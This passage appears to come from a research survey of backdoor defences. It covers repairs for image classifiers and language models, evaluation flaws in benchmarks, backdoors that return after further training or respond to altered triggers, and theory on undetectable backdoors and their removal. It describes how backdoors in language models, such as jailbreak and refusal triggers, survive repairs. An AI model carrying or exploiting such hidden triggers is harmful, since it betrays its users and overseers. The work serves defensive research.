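|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim, and harmful answers to train on | 600 examples, under nine minutes | Weak or absent in the one pairing tested |
| Removing one of eight | In the tests, triggers of nearly the same form | About 84 million tokens for removal and 210 million for planting | Between language and case, but not to fixed sentences |
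| Locphylax | Clean data for the task | Two rounds of fine-tuning | From a neutral reply to prefixes, wrong labels and jailbreaks |

Locphylax has the broadest results, because its planted reply was unrelated to the attacker's goal. The defender has a clean part of the training data, and the experiments used a matching dataset for each kind of attack, although Lin and colleagues describe the defender as having no prior knowledge of the backdoor. The second stage may therefore have trained the model on the task that the backdoor disrupted. In the failed test by Iwahana and colleagues, the dummy backdoor concerned ordinary requests and the unknown one concerned harmful requests, so removing the dummy did not train the model to refuse. Running Locphylax with clean data from an unrelated task would show how much of its success depends on this match.

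In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for features that different backdoors share, without planting an additional backdoor. For each of three backdoors, they ran a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed most. The first backdoor jailbroke the model, the second made it output a fixed threatening message, and the third made it refuse every request unless the prompt contained a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

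They then suppressed each of the five features in models with other backdoors. One feature completely stopped a refusal backdoor and reduced ASR by 81% for a backdoor that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country. It had no effect on a backdoor that changed sentiment labels, but a different feature reduced that backdoor's ASR by 96%. Backdoors with unrelated purposes therefore seem to share a small set of features, but no single feature controls every backdoor. For a sentiment backdoor edited directly into the weights, the most effective feature reduced ASR by only 42%.

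Amplifying features on clean prompts gave less convincing results. Amplifying each of the five features made the fine-tuned model give the wrong sentiment label on at least 65% of prompts. But when a task has only two possible labels, strongly amplifying any feature may easily change the model's answer, whether or not the feature belongs to the backdoor.

Li and Kim's results also bear on whether backdoors that produce different behaviours share components. The invented replies they give as examples are all insults, but their repair reduced the average ASR of refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B from 82.0% to 6.7%. On the 13-billion-weight version, it left 26.5% when they edited the full model. Their method scores components by how much the invented backdoors change them and by how well the directions of those changes agree. In a test on one refusal backdoor, scoring by size alone left an ASR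 of 10.3%, while scoring by agreement alone left 77.0%. Different backdoors may therefore change the same components in different ways.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim still has to guess what to plant. Bouger and colleagues' results seem to favour a fixed sentence, because removing it weakened some other kinds of backdoor. But the dummy that failed against jailbreaks was also a fixed sentence. An attacker who expects this kind of repair could make the choice harder by training a backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of likely dummies. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

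## Testing whether a repair worked and what it cost

Most evaluations of a repair measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the original trigger and the loss in clean accuracy. But a backdoor can be easy to restore even when the ASR is low, and removing the backdoor may account for little of the lost accuracy.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

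Test results depend on the dataset. When Abad and colleagues ran existing defences on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation severely reduced clean accuracy. The only one they tested that kept accuracy high and brought the attack success rate close to zero filters the data before training, so it cannot repair a model that is already trained.

### A shared benchmark and its rating

Different papers use different attacks, networks and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a common code base, which contained 16 attacks and 27 defences in January 2024. The July version had 20 attacks and 32 defences, and reported on 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence across four models, four datasets and five shares of poisoned data.

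The benchmark's defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines removal and cost in one number:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\big].$$

Here $\Delta A$ is the fall in ASR and $\Delta Q$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts ASR from 100% to zero without losing accuracy scores 1. A repair that cuts ASR from 98% to 2% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores $\tfrac12(0.96-0.03+1)=0.965$. If accuracy rose from 90% to 93% instead, the second maximum would be zero and the score would be 0.98, the same as if accuracy had not changed.

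### Repairing a model that was never poisoned

Researchers usually measure the damage from a repair by comparing the poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) pointed out in *TARE* that this comparison cannot separate the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor from the damage the repair would do to any model. Their audit is named after the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the scale's reading.

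For each poisoned model, Xu and colleagues trained a twin with the same recipe and seed but little or no poison. BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They used a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 5%, and then applied the same repair to both models.

Write $Q$ for clean accuracy, $\theta_p$ for the poisoned model, $\theta_t$ for its twin and $R$ for the repair. The three quantities are

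$$c_{\text{reported}}=Q(\theta_p)-Q(R\theta_p),\qquad c_{\text{twin}}=Q(\theta_t)-Q(R\theta_t),\qquad d=c_{\text{reported}}-c_{\text{twin}}.$$

For I-BAU, which searches for a harmful perturbation and trains the network to resist it, the average accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Before I-BAU | After I-BAU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65% | 87.80% | 3.85 points |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 88.01% | 5.70 points |

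The reported accuracy loss is 3.85 points and the twin's is 5.70, a difference of $3.85-5.70=-1.85$ points. I-BAU therefore lowered accuracy more on the twin, which had no backdoor to remove. The next table gives the same quantities, in percentage points, for all eight defences the audit ran against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over eleven seeds, except in the Neural Cleanse row, which covers only the eight seeds where it removed the backdoor.

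| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

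Seven of the eight repairs lowered the twin's score by 0.13 to 5.70 points, though the smallest of these losses is barely measurable. Fine-tuning a twin that had seen no poisoned images lowered its score by 0.07 points, which is compatible with zero. Neural Cleanse changes a model only if it detects a trigger, and it falsely detected a trigger in five of the eleven twins.

The eighth defence, anti-backdoor learning, looks for training examples that a model learns unusually quickly and makes the model unlearn them. It ruined most of the twins, presumably because there was almost no poison to find and it unlearned ordinary examples instead.

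Xu and colleagues show that the difference does not measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. The poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins, and a model's starting accuracy affects how much a repair can lower it. When the researchers lowered a model's starting accuracy in two other ways, the resulting differences had opposite signs. They therefore publish the twin's loss next to the reported accuracy loss and do not subtract one from the other.

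The twin's loss matters most to a user who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected loss from a repair is $(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}}+p\,c_{\text{reported}}$. With $p=0.1$, the expected loss is $0.9\times2.70+0.1\times1.39=2.57$ points for shared adversarial unlearning and 0.51 points for Neural Attention Distillation. The reported losses alone would favor shared adversarial unlearning. This is only an illustration, since none of the reversals that Xu and colleagues found with the patch trigger held up on two other attacks.

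### One setting that reversed the sign of the cost

Some repairs on BackdoorBench's leaderboard seem to make a model more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a setting used to train the benchmark's poisoned models.

Training usually ends with a falling learning rate, which lets the weights settle. The benchmark never lowered the rate for three of the sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), because it scheduled the first reduction for epoch 100, when training also stopped. An epoch is one pass over the training data. The attacks' developers had used this schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

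To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of two attacks and changed nothing else. The last column gives the twin's loss, averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, with negative values indicating a gain.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Twin's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (warping) | Constant, as in the benchmark | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
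| WaNet (warping) | Falling | 94.18% | 0.78 points |
| BadNets (patch) | Falling, as in the benchmark | 93.71% | 0.50 points |
| BadNets (patch) | Constant | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

Whether accuracy rises or falls after a repair depends on the learning rate, not the attack. A repair that fine-tunes the network also finishes any incomplete training, so an undertrained model gains accuracy whether or not it has a backdoor. On the public leaderboard, fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation each brought CIFAR-10 models with accuracies up to 31 points apart to within about 3.5 points of each other. If a repair always brings accuracy to 92%, for example, a model that starts at 94% loses two points and one that starts at 90% gains two.

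The rating counts these gains as zero. This happened in 13 of 15 leaderboard entries for the three undertrained attacks and in none of 25 entries for properly trained ones. One of the authors read 48 papers that proposed defences and cited the benchmark, and judged that two of them based a claim of no accuracy loss on the undertrained models. One of the two, on a defence called CGD, reported an accuracy gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. In the audit's rerun, CGD also raised the never-poisoned twin's accuracy by 2.43 points, but once the learning rate fell as usual, CGD lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.41 points.

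The audit does not change how defences rank against a single attack. They all start from the same poisoned model, so the difference between their reported accuracy drops equals the difference between their final accuracies. The starting accuracy matters when someone compares drops across attacks, or treats a rise in accuracy after a repair as proof that the repair did no harm.

### Clean data and the choice of settings

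The amount of clean data available for a repair can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. On a never-poisoned model, Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore hard to compare across papers that don't report how much clean data the defender had.

Repairs also appear less damaging when the evaluator uses information that a defender lacks. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using ASR on the test set. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

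A repair that does little damage is still not useful if the backdoor remains. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation together removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 cases against four properly trained attacks other than the patch, although their twins lost just 0.1 to 1.1 points on average.

These experiments all used small images and convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues also tried the method on language models, but only as an exploratory check, and they base no claims on the results.

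### Why a low attack success rate is weak evidence

ASR measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's output, but not how close the network comes to producing it the rest of the time. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5, and the trigger raises the score of the attacker's class from 0 to 8. If a repair reduces that increase to 4, the correct class has the higher score and ASR falls to zero, but half of the trigger's effect remains. Adding slightly more than 1 to the attacker's score would make the backdoor work again. In a network that never had the backdoor, it would take more than 5.

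Two papers from 2024 tested whether repaired image classifiers have this weakness. One trained the repaired networks a little further, and the other changed the trigger.

### Backdoors that return after further training

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired networks with five methods, then trained them briefly on a small dataset that included a few poisoned images. The methods were ANP, I-BAU, sharpness-aware fine-tuning, feature shift tuning (which resets the final layer before fine-tuning) and BTI (which reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it).

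The two controls were a network that had never had a backdoor and a network repaired by backdoor unlearning with the true trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. Every experiment used three seeds.

| Network | ASR after repair | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% (no repair) | 2.7% |
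| Unlearning with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Reconstructed trigger (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |

All seven networks would have looked safe before the further training, but afterwards only the two controls still did, and the five practical repairs had failed. The never-backdoored network learned almost nothing from the same data, so the five repaired networks must have kept something from their original backdoor. The test needs this control because slightly more poison would have taught the patch backdoor to a clean network too.

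The results are also relevant to how accurate a reconstructed trigger has to be. Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger lowered the attack success rate as much as unlearning with the true trigger, but only the repair that used the true trigger remained effective.

The effect was strong but not universal. On a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, for example, the patch trigger's ASR recovered to only 17.9%. The further training always included poisoned images, so the experiment does not show that backdoors return when a user trains a repaired model on clean data.

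Min and colleagues also searched for small changes to triggered images that would reactivate the backdoor without changing the weights. These changes raised ASR by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on a clean network. The search selected for this difference, which makes it less informative. An earlier version found changes that fooled the clean network too, and they then added a penalty against changes that worked on a correctly repaired network.

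### How far a repair moves the weights

To explain why backdoors came back, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1 .$$

Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks and measured the attack success rate (ASR) at mixtures ranging from fully backdoored ($t = 0$) to fully repaired ($t = 1$). For the practical repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the mixture was more than half backdoored. With unlearning on the true trigger, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. They conclude that the practical repairs leave the network too close to the backdoored one, so a little training is enough to restore the backdoor.

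Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the weights further away. In each round it takes a step from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update $W$:

$$\min_W\ L\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}\Big).$$

The loss $L$ covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, both with correct labels, and $\rho$ sets the size of the step. If $W=(1,2)$, $W_0=(4,6)$ and $\rho=0.5$, the difference $W_0-W$ is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. The method therefore moves 0.5 toward $W_0$ and calculates the gradient at $(1.3, 2.4)$. The backdoor is stronger there, so the gradient can still help weaken it after ASR at $W$ has fallen to almost zero.

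In the ResNet-18 experiment, the ASR was 2.2% after this repair and rose to only 4.6% after further training. The repair used the same kind of reconstructed trigger as BTI, so the extra step probably explains the improvement, which supports the account of why backdoors return.

The method is harder to use than these figures suggest. On CIFAR-10, $\rho$ was 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender would not know which attack they faced. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the largest step that keeps clean accuracy above a set level. Results were also weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where average clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2% and ASR reached 7.5% after further training.

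### Backdoors that respond to an altered trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again on a repaired network, without changing the network's weights. They tested seven attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10. They searched in two ways, first with access to the repaired network's weights and then with only the ability to submit images and see the scores.

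| Repair | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered trigger (weights known) | ASR, altered trigger (scores only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Feature shift tuning | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

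The same search also works on networks that never had a backdoor, so these numbers alone don't show that the repairs failed. Almost any image classifier is vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes. On the same architecture and dataset, altered triggers reached 85.0% on clean networks and 93.9% on repaired ones when the attacker knew the weights. Altered triggers reached 57.0% and 59.9% when the attacker knew only the scores. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on a leftover backdoor.

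Tiny ImageNet gives much better evidence. With the weights known, the altered triggers succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on repaired ones. With only the scores, they succeeded 14.0% of the time on clean networks and 40.8% on repaired ones.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what remained inside the repaired networks. They used trigger-activated change (TAC) to pick out the units most involved in the backdoor, then compared those units' activations on triggered images between networks. Write $S_{RB}$ for the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network in one layer, and $S_{CB}$ for that between a clean and the backdoored network. Identical activations have a similarity of 1. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

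$$\frac{S_{RB}-S_{CB}}{1-S_{CB}},$$

which is 1 if the repair changed nothing and 0 if the repaired network is no more like the backdoored one than a clean network is. With $S_{RB}=0.8$ and $S_{CB}=0.5$, a layer contributes $0.3/0.5=0.6$.

The coefficient stayed well above zero even where the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero, and for most attacks a higher coefficient was associated with a higher ASR for the altered trigger. It was particularly high after feature shift tuning, which is consistent with that repair mainly cutting the connection to the final layer. Some of the similarity may come from the weights a repaired network inherits from the backdoored one, rather than from the backdoor itself. Repairing a matching network that was never poisoned and measuring its similarity to the backdoored network would help separate the two.

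Altered triggers also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After a repair designed for such models, ASR was 26.8% with the original triggers and 80.5% with altered ones.

Zhu and colleagues tried a partial remedy, adding random noise to every image the network received. The strongest noise they tested cut clean accuracy to about 70% or less and still left an ASR between 57% and 75%. They suggest designing future repairs to lower the coefficient as well as ASR, although a defender can't optimise the coefficient directly.

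Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that a backdoor may fail even in an unrepaired network when the test trigger looks different from the one used in training. A tester who uses an altered trigger to judge a repair therefore has to confirm first that it activates the backdoor in the unrepaired network.

### Evidence from language models

The image experiments have not yet been exactly replicated in language models, but some later work covers parts of the question. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments in which the defender planted a known backdoor in a model and then removed it. Planting it erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When the models contained up to four backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. The experiments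 also showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. ASR measures only whether the model acts, so it could be zero in a model that still recognises the trigger.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a test that resembles ordinary use more than retraining on poison does. The model first goes through clean-up training on harmless examples of the poisoned task, sentiment classification. It then trains further on programming and mathematics, as it might if its user knew nothing about the backdoor. Measuring ASR after each stage shows whether the backdoor survives normal changes to the model.

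On cost, accuracy on one task says little about a model that people use for many. Kim and colleagues evaluated NEEDLE, their edit that deletes a backdoor direction, on tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and following instructions. They also counted harmful answers to harmful requests, and measured how far each repair changed the model's predictions on clean prompts. For the last of these they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

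$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of next token $i$ before and after the repair. If two tokens are equally likely before the repair and have probabilities of 62% and 38% after it, the divergence is about 0.03. If they have probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51. These are the averages over six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B:

| Repair | ASR | Relative loss of capability | Change in harmful answers | KL divergence |
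|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 points | 0.03 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 points | 0.54 |
| Backdoor unlearning | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 points | 0.50 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 points | 0.64 |
| Li and Kim's repair | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 points | 0.73 |

CROW did nearly as well as NEEDLE on ASR, but it reduced the model's measured capability by about a seventh and made it much more likely to answer harmful requests. Plain fine-tuning barely changed the average rate of harmful answers, but the standard deviation across the six backdoors was 12.9 points, so the rate rose substantially for some and fell for others.

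All of these changes are measured relative to the backdoored model, and the evaluation doesn't include a matching model trained without poisoned data. Three of the repairs appear to improve capability slightly, but the extra training itself could be responsible, as with the undertrained image classifiers.

### A test protocol

Someone who wants to evaluate a repair method can plant the backdoors and therefore knows the triggers. The evidence above suggests this procedure:

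1. Train several poisoned models with different seeds, and a never-poisoned twin for each. Eleven seeds were not too many in the audit, where the 95% confidence interval for ANP's cost to the twin still ran from 0.39 to 4.60 points.
2. Choose the repair's settings and stopping point without looking at ASR, and state how much clean data the repair uses. Then apply the identical repair to the poisoned models and their twins.
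3. Measure ASR and recovered accuracy with the original trigger and with altered triggers that worked before the repair. Use enough inputs to detect a small remaining ASR.
4. Train the repaired models and their twins a little further, once on clean data from another task and once on data that contains a trace of the original poison. Measure ASR again after each.
5. Compare the models and their twins before and after the repair on clean accuracy, including accuracy for each class. For a language model, add tests of general capability, harmful answers and changes in its predictions on clean prompts.

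The twin makes the results much easier to interpret, as these invented results for one repair show:

| Measurement | Repaired model | Repaired twin |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, original trigger | 2% | 1% |
| ASR, altered trigger | 48% | 45% |
| ASR after further training with a trace of poison | 85% | 3% |
| Clean accuracy lost | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

The altered trigger is a weak test here, because it works almost as well on a model that never had a backdoor. The further training shows that the repair failed, because only the poisoned model relearns the attacker's behaviour. Most of the accuracy loss would occur in any model given this repair.

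A defender with a downloaded suspect model has neither the trigger nor a twin, and can run only the capability tests on it. To estimate in advance how much a repair will degrade the model, the defender can apply the repair to separately trained clean models with the same architecture and training recipe. Xu and colleagues found that a clean model of this kind predicted the twin's accuracy after repair with an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and shared adversarial unlearning. The average error was 1.6 to 6.8 points for ANP, I-BAU, Neural Cleanse and anti-backdoor learning, so a defender using those methods would need to average over several clean models.

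## What can be guaranteed about finding and removing backdoors

A repaired model can pass every test a defender thinks of and still contain a backdoor. Theorists have asked whether any practical test could find every backdoor, and whether a defender can remove one without finding it. The answers depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, what kind of model contains it and what the defender knows about the task.

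### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

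One result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester of this kind can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist.

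The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input activates the backdoor only if it carries a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Forging one is infeasible even with access to the weights, so a trigger search like Neural Cleanse would fail too. However, the construction does not hide the part of the network that checks signatures. A defender who recognised that part could delete it without learning a trigger.

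Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent never changes. The new network has enough redundancy that changing any one weight does not affect its output, so every gradient is zero. The theorem does not cover pruning or adding noise to many weights at once, and a network that fine-tuning does not change would look suspicious.

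### When the weights reveal nothing either

Their other result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even a defender who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training cannot detect the backdoor efficiently. The result applies to two training procedures for networks with a single hidden layer, both of which draw that layer's weights at random and train only the output layer. One uses cosine units, a method called random Fourier features, and the other uses ReLU units.

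The attacker follows the prescribed procedure on the client's own data, but replaces its random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. A test that detected the backdoor would also distinguish the patterned numbers from truly random ones. For the cosine networks, such a test would solve lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it would solve another problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution.

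*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Ordinary image classifiers and language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoor could survive such training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later extensions, including one to a class of deep networks and language models. That extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still-impractical way of scrambling programs.

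### What the theorems imply about poisoned data

These results do not rule out detecting ordinary data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that it is usually detectable, because existing methods can find traces of it in a network's internal representations.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker's training procedure has to learn to recognise the trigger from the labels of the training examples alone. A defender with as many examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well.

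Suppose the procedure produces models that miss a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and wrongly respond to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. The defender's error rate is then at most

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

If the shares are 4% and 1%, and half the inputs contain the trigger, the error rate is at most 2.5%. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant by poisoning.

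Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the accuracy of the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance when learning the rule amounted to solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered examples, but real defenders often have none. It covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It does not apply to attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as in the 2022 constructions.

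### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The method relies on a known pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct function $f$ is linear, so that $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. Then for any $r$,

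$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

Instead of asking the suspect model $g$ about $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random and computes $g(x+r)-g(r)$.

For example, let the inputs be the digits 0 to 9, and let the correct function be $3x$, keeping only the last digit of every result. The backdoored model is correct except at $x=7$, where it gives 5 instead of 1. These are some of the defender's possible calculations for $x=7$, where a difference of −3 counts as 7:

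| $r$ | $x+r$ | $g(x+r)$ | $g(r)$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The defender queries the model at 7 only when $r=0$ or $r=7$, so only those values give a wrong answer. A random $r$ therefore gives the correct answer 80% of the time, although the model itself is always wrong on this input.

The same argument gives a general bound. When the arithmetic wraps around like this, $r$ and $x+r$ are each equally likely to be any input, whatever $x$ is. If the model is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, each query has a probability $\varepsilon$ of returning a wrong value, so

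$$\Pr\big[g(x+r)-g(r)\neq f(x)\big]\le 2\varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4, the defender can make errors as rare as needed by repeating the calculation with new values of $r$ and taking the majority answer. After $k$ repetitions, the probability of error is at most $e^{-2k(1/2-2\varepsilon)^2}$. This bound is loose, and in the example, where $\varepsilon=10\%$, nine repetitions reduce the actual error probability from 20% to about 2% or less.

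The attacker gains nothing by choosing $x$ carefully, because the defender's queries are random. To defeat the method, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs. The defender would notice this when measuring clean accuracy on random examples.

### From whole numbers to real measurements

Most real inputs do not wrap around. If each input must lie within a certain range, $x+r$ may fall outside it or land too often in a region that the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a different calculation for linear functions on a bounded convex set. The defender draws two random points on a line through $x$, each equally likely, on its own, to be anywhere in the set. The defender then extrapolates linearly from the model's answers at those points to estimate the value at $x$, repeats the procedure several times and takes the median of the estimates.

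This magnifies small errors. If the two points are at distances 0.99 and 1.00 from $x$, the estimate is $100g_1-99g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the model's answers. An error of 0.001 in each answer can become an error of 0.199. Random points in many dimensions tend to lie at similar distances from $x$, so the problem grows with the number of dimensions $n$. The theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of the correct line if the model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, the model's error has to be 20,000 times smaller than $\delta$. Even then, the attacker can choose where the answer falls within the margin $\delta$.

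The calculation needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$. The number of examples needed to fit a new linear model grows at least in proportion to $n$. The method also works for polynomials of degree $d$, but errors can then grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$.

For some tasks, the defender can rebuild the whole model. If every input consists of $n$ values that are each 1 or −1, any function of them is a weighted sum of products such as $x_1x_3$. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random and every non-zero weight in the correct function is at least 0.3 in size. If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, each of its weights is within 0.1 of the correct one. Products in the correct function therefore have weights of at least 0.2 in size in the suspect model, while all others have weights of at most 0.1. The defender can find the right products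 by querying the suspect model, then estimate their weights from trusted examples. The rebuilt model takes only the list of products from the suspect model, and the attacker could not have altered that list without making the suspect model less accurate.

Shallow decision trees are functions of this kind. Researchers conjecture that some of them can't be learned efficiently from random examples alone, so the suspect model is still useful to the defender.

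All these guarantees depend on the task's correct answers following a suitable pattern. If they follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs give no information about the correct answer on $x$, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that removal is then no easier than learning from scratch. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions has a suitable pattern, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their own results as preliminary evidence for real models. Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of $x$ doesn't give the same protection, because it queries the model only near $x$, where an attacker can corrupt every answer with little effect on overall accuracy.

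### How defence relates to learning

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks each input as it arrives. They define the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function $f$ from a known class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
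4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

These guarantees assume that the attacker can't choose the trigger. An attacker who could choose it could pick two functions that each look like a backdoored version of the other, and the defender could only guess which one was backdoored. Real attackers usually do choose their triggers, such as a sticker or a phrase, so the guarantees don't directly apply to them.

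For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ is a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. Defence is therefore reliable only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

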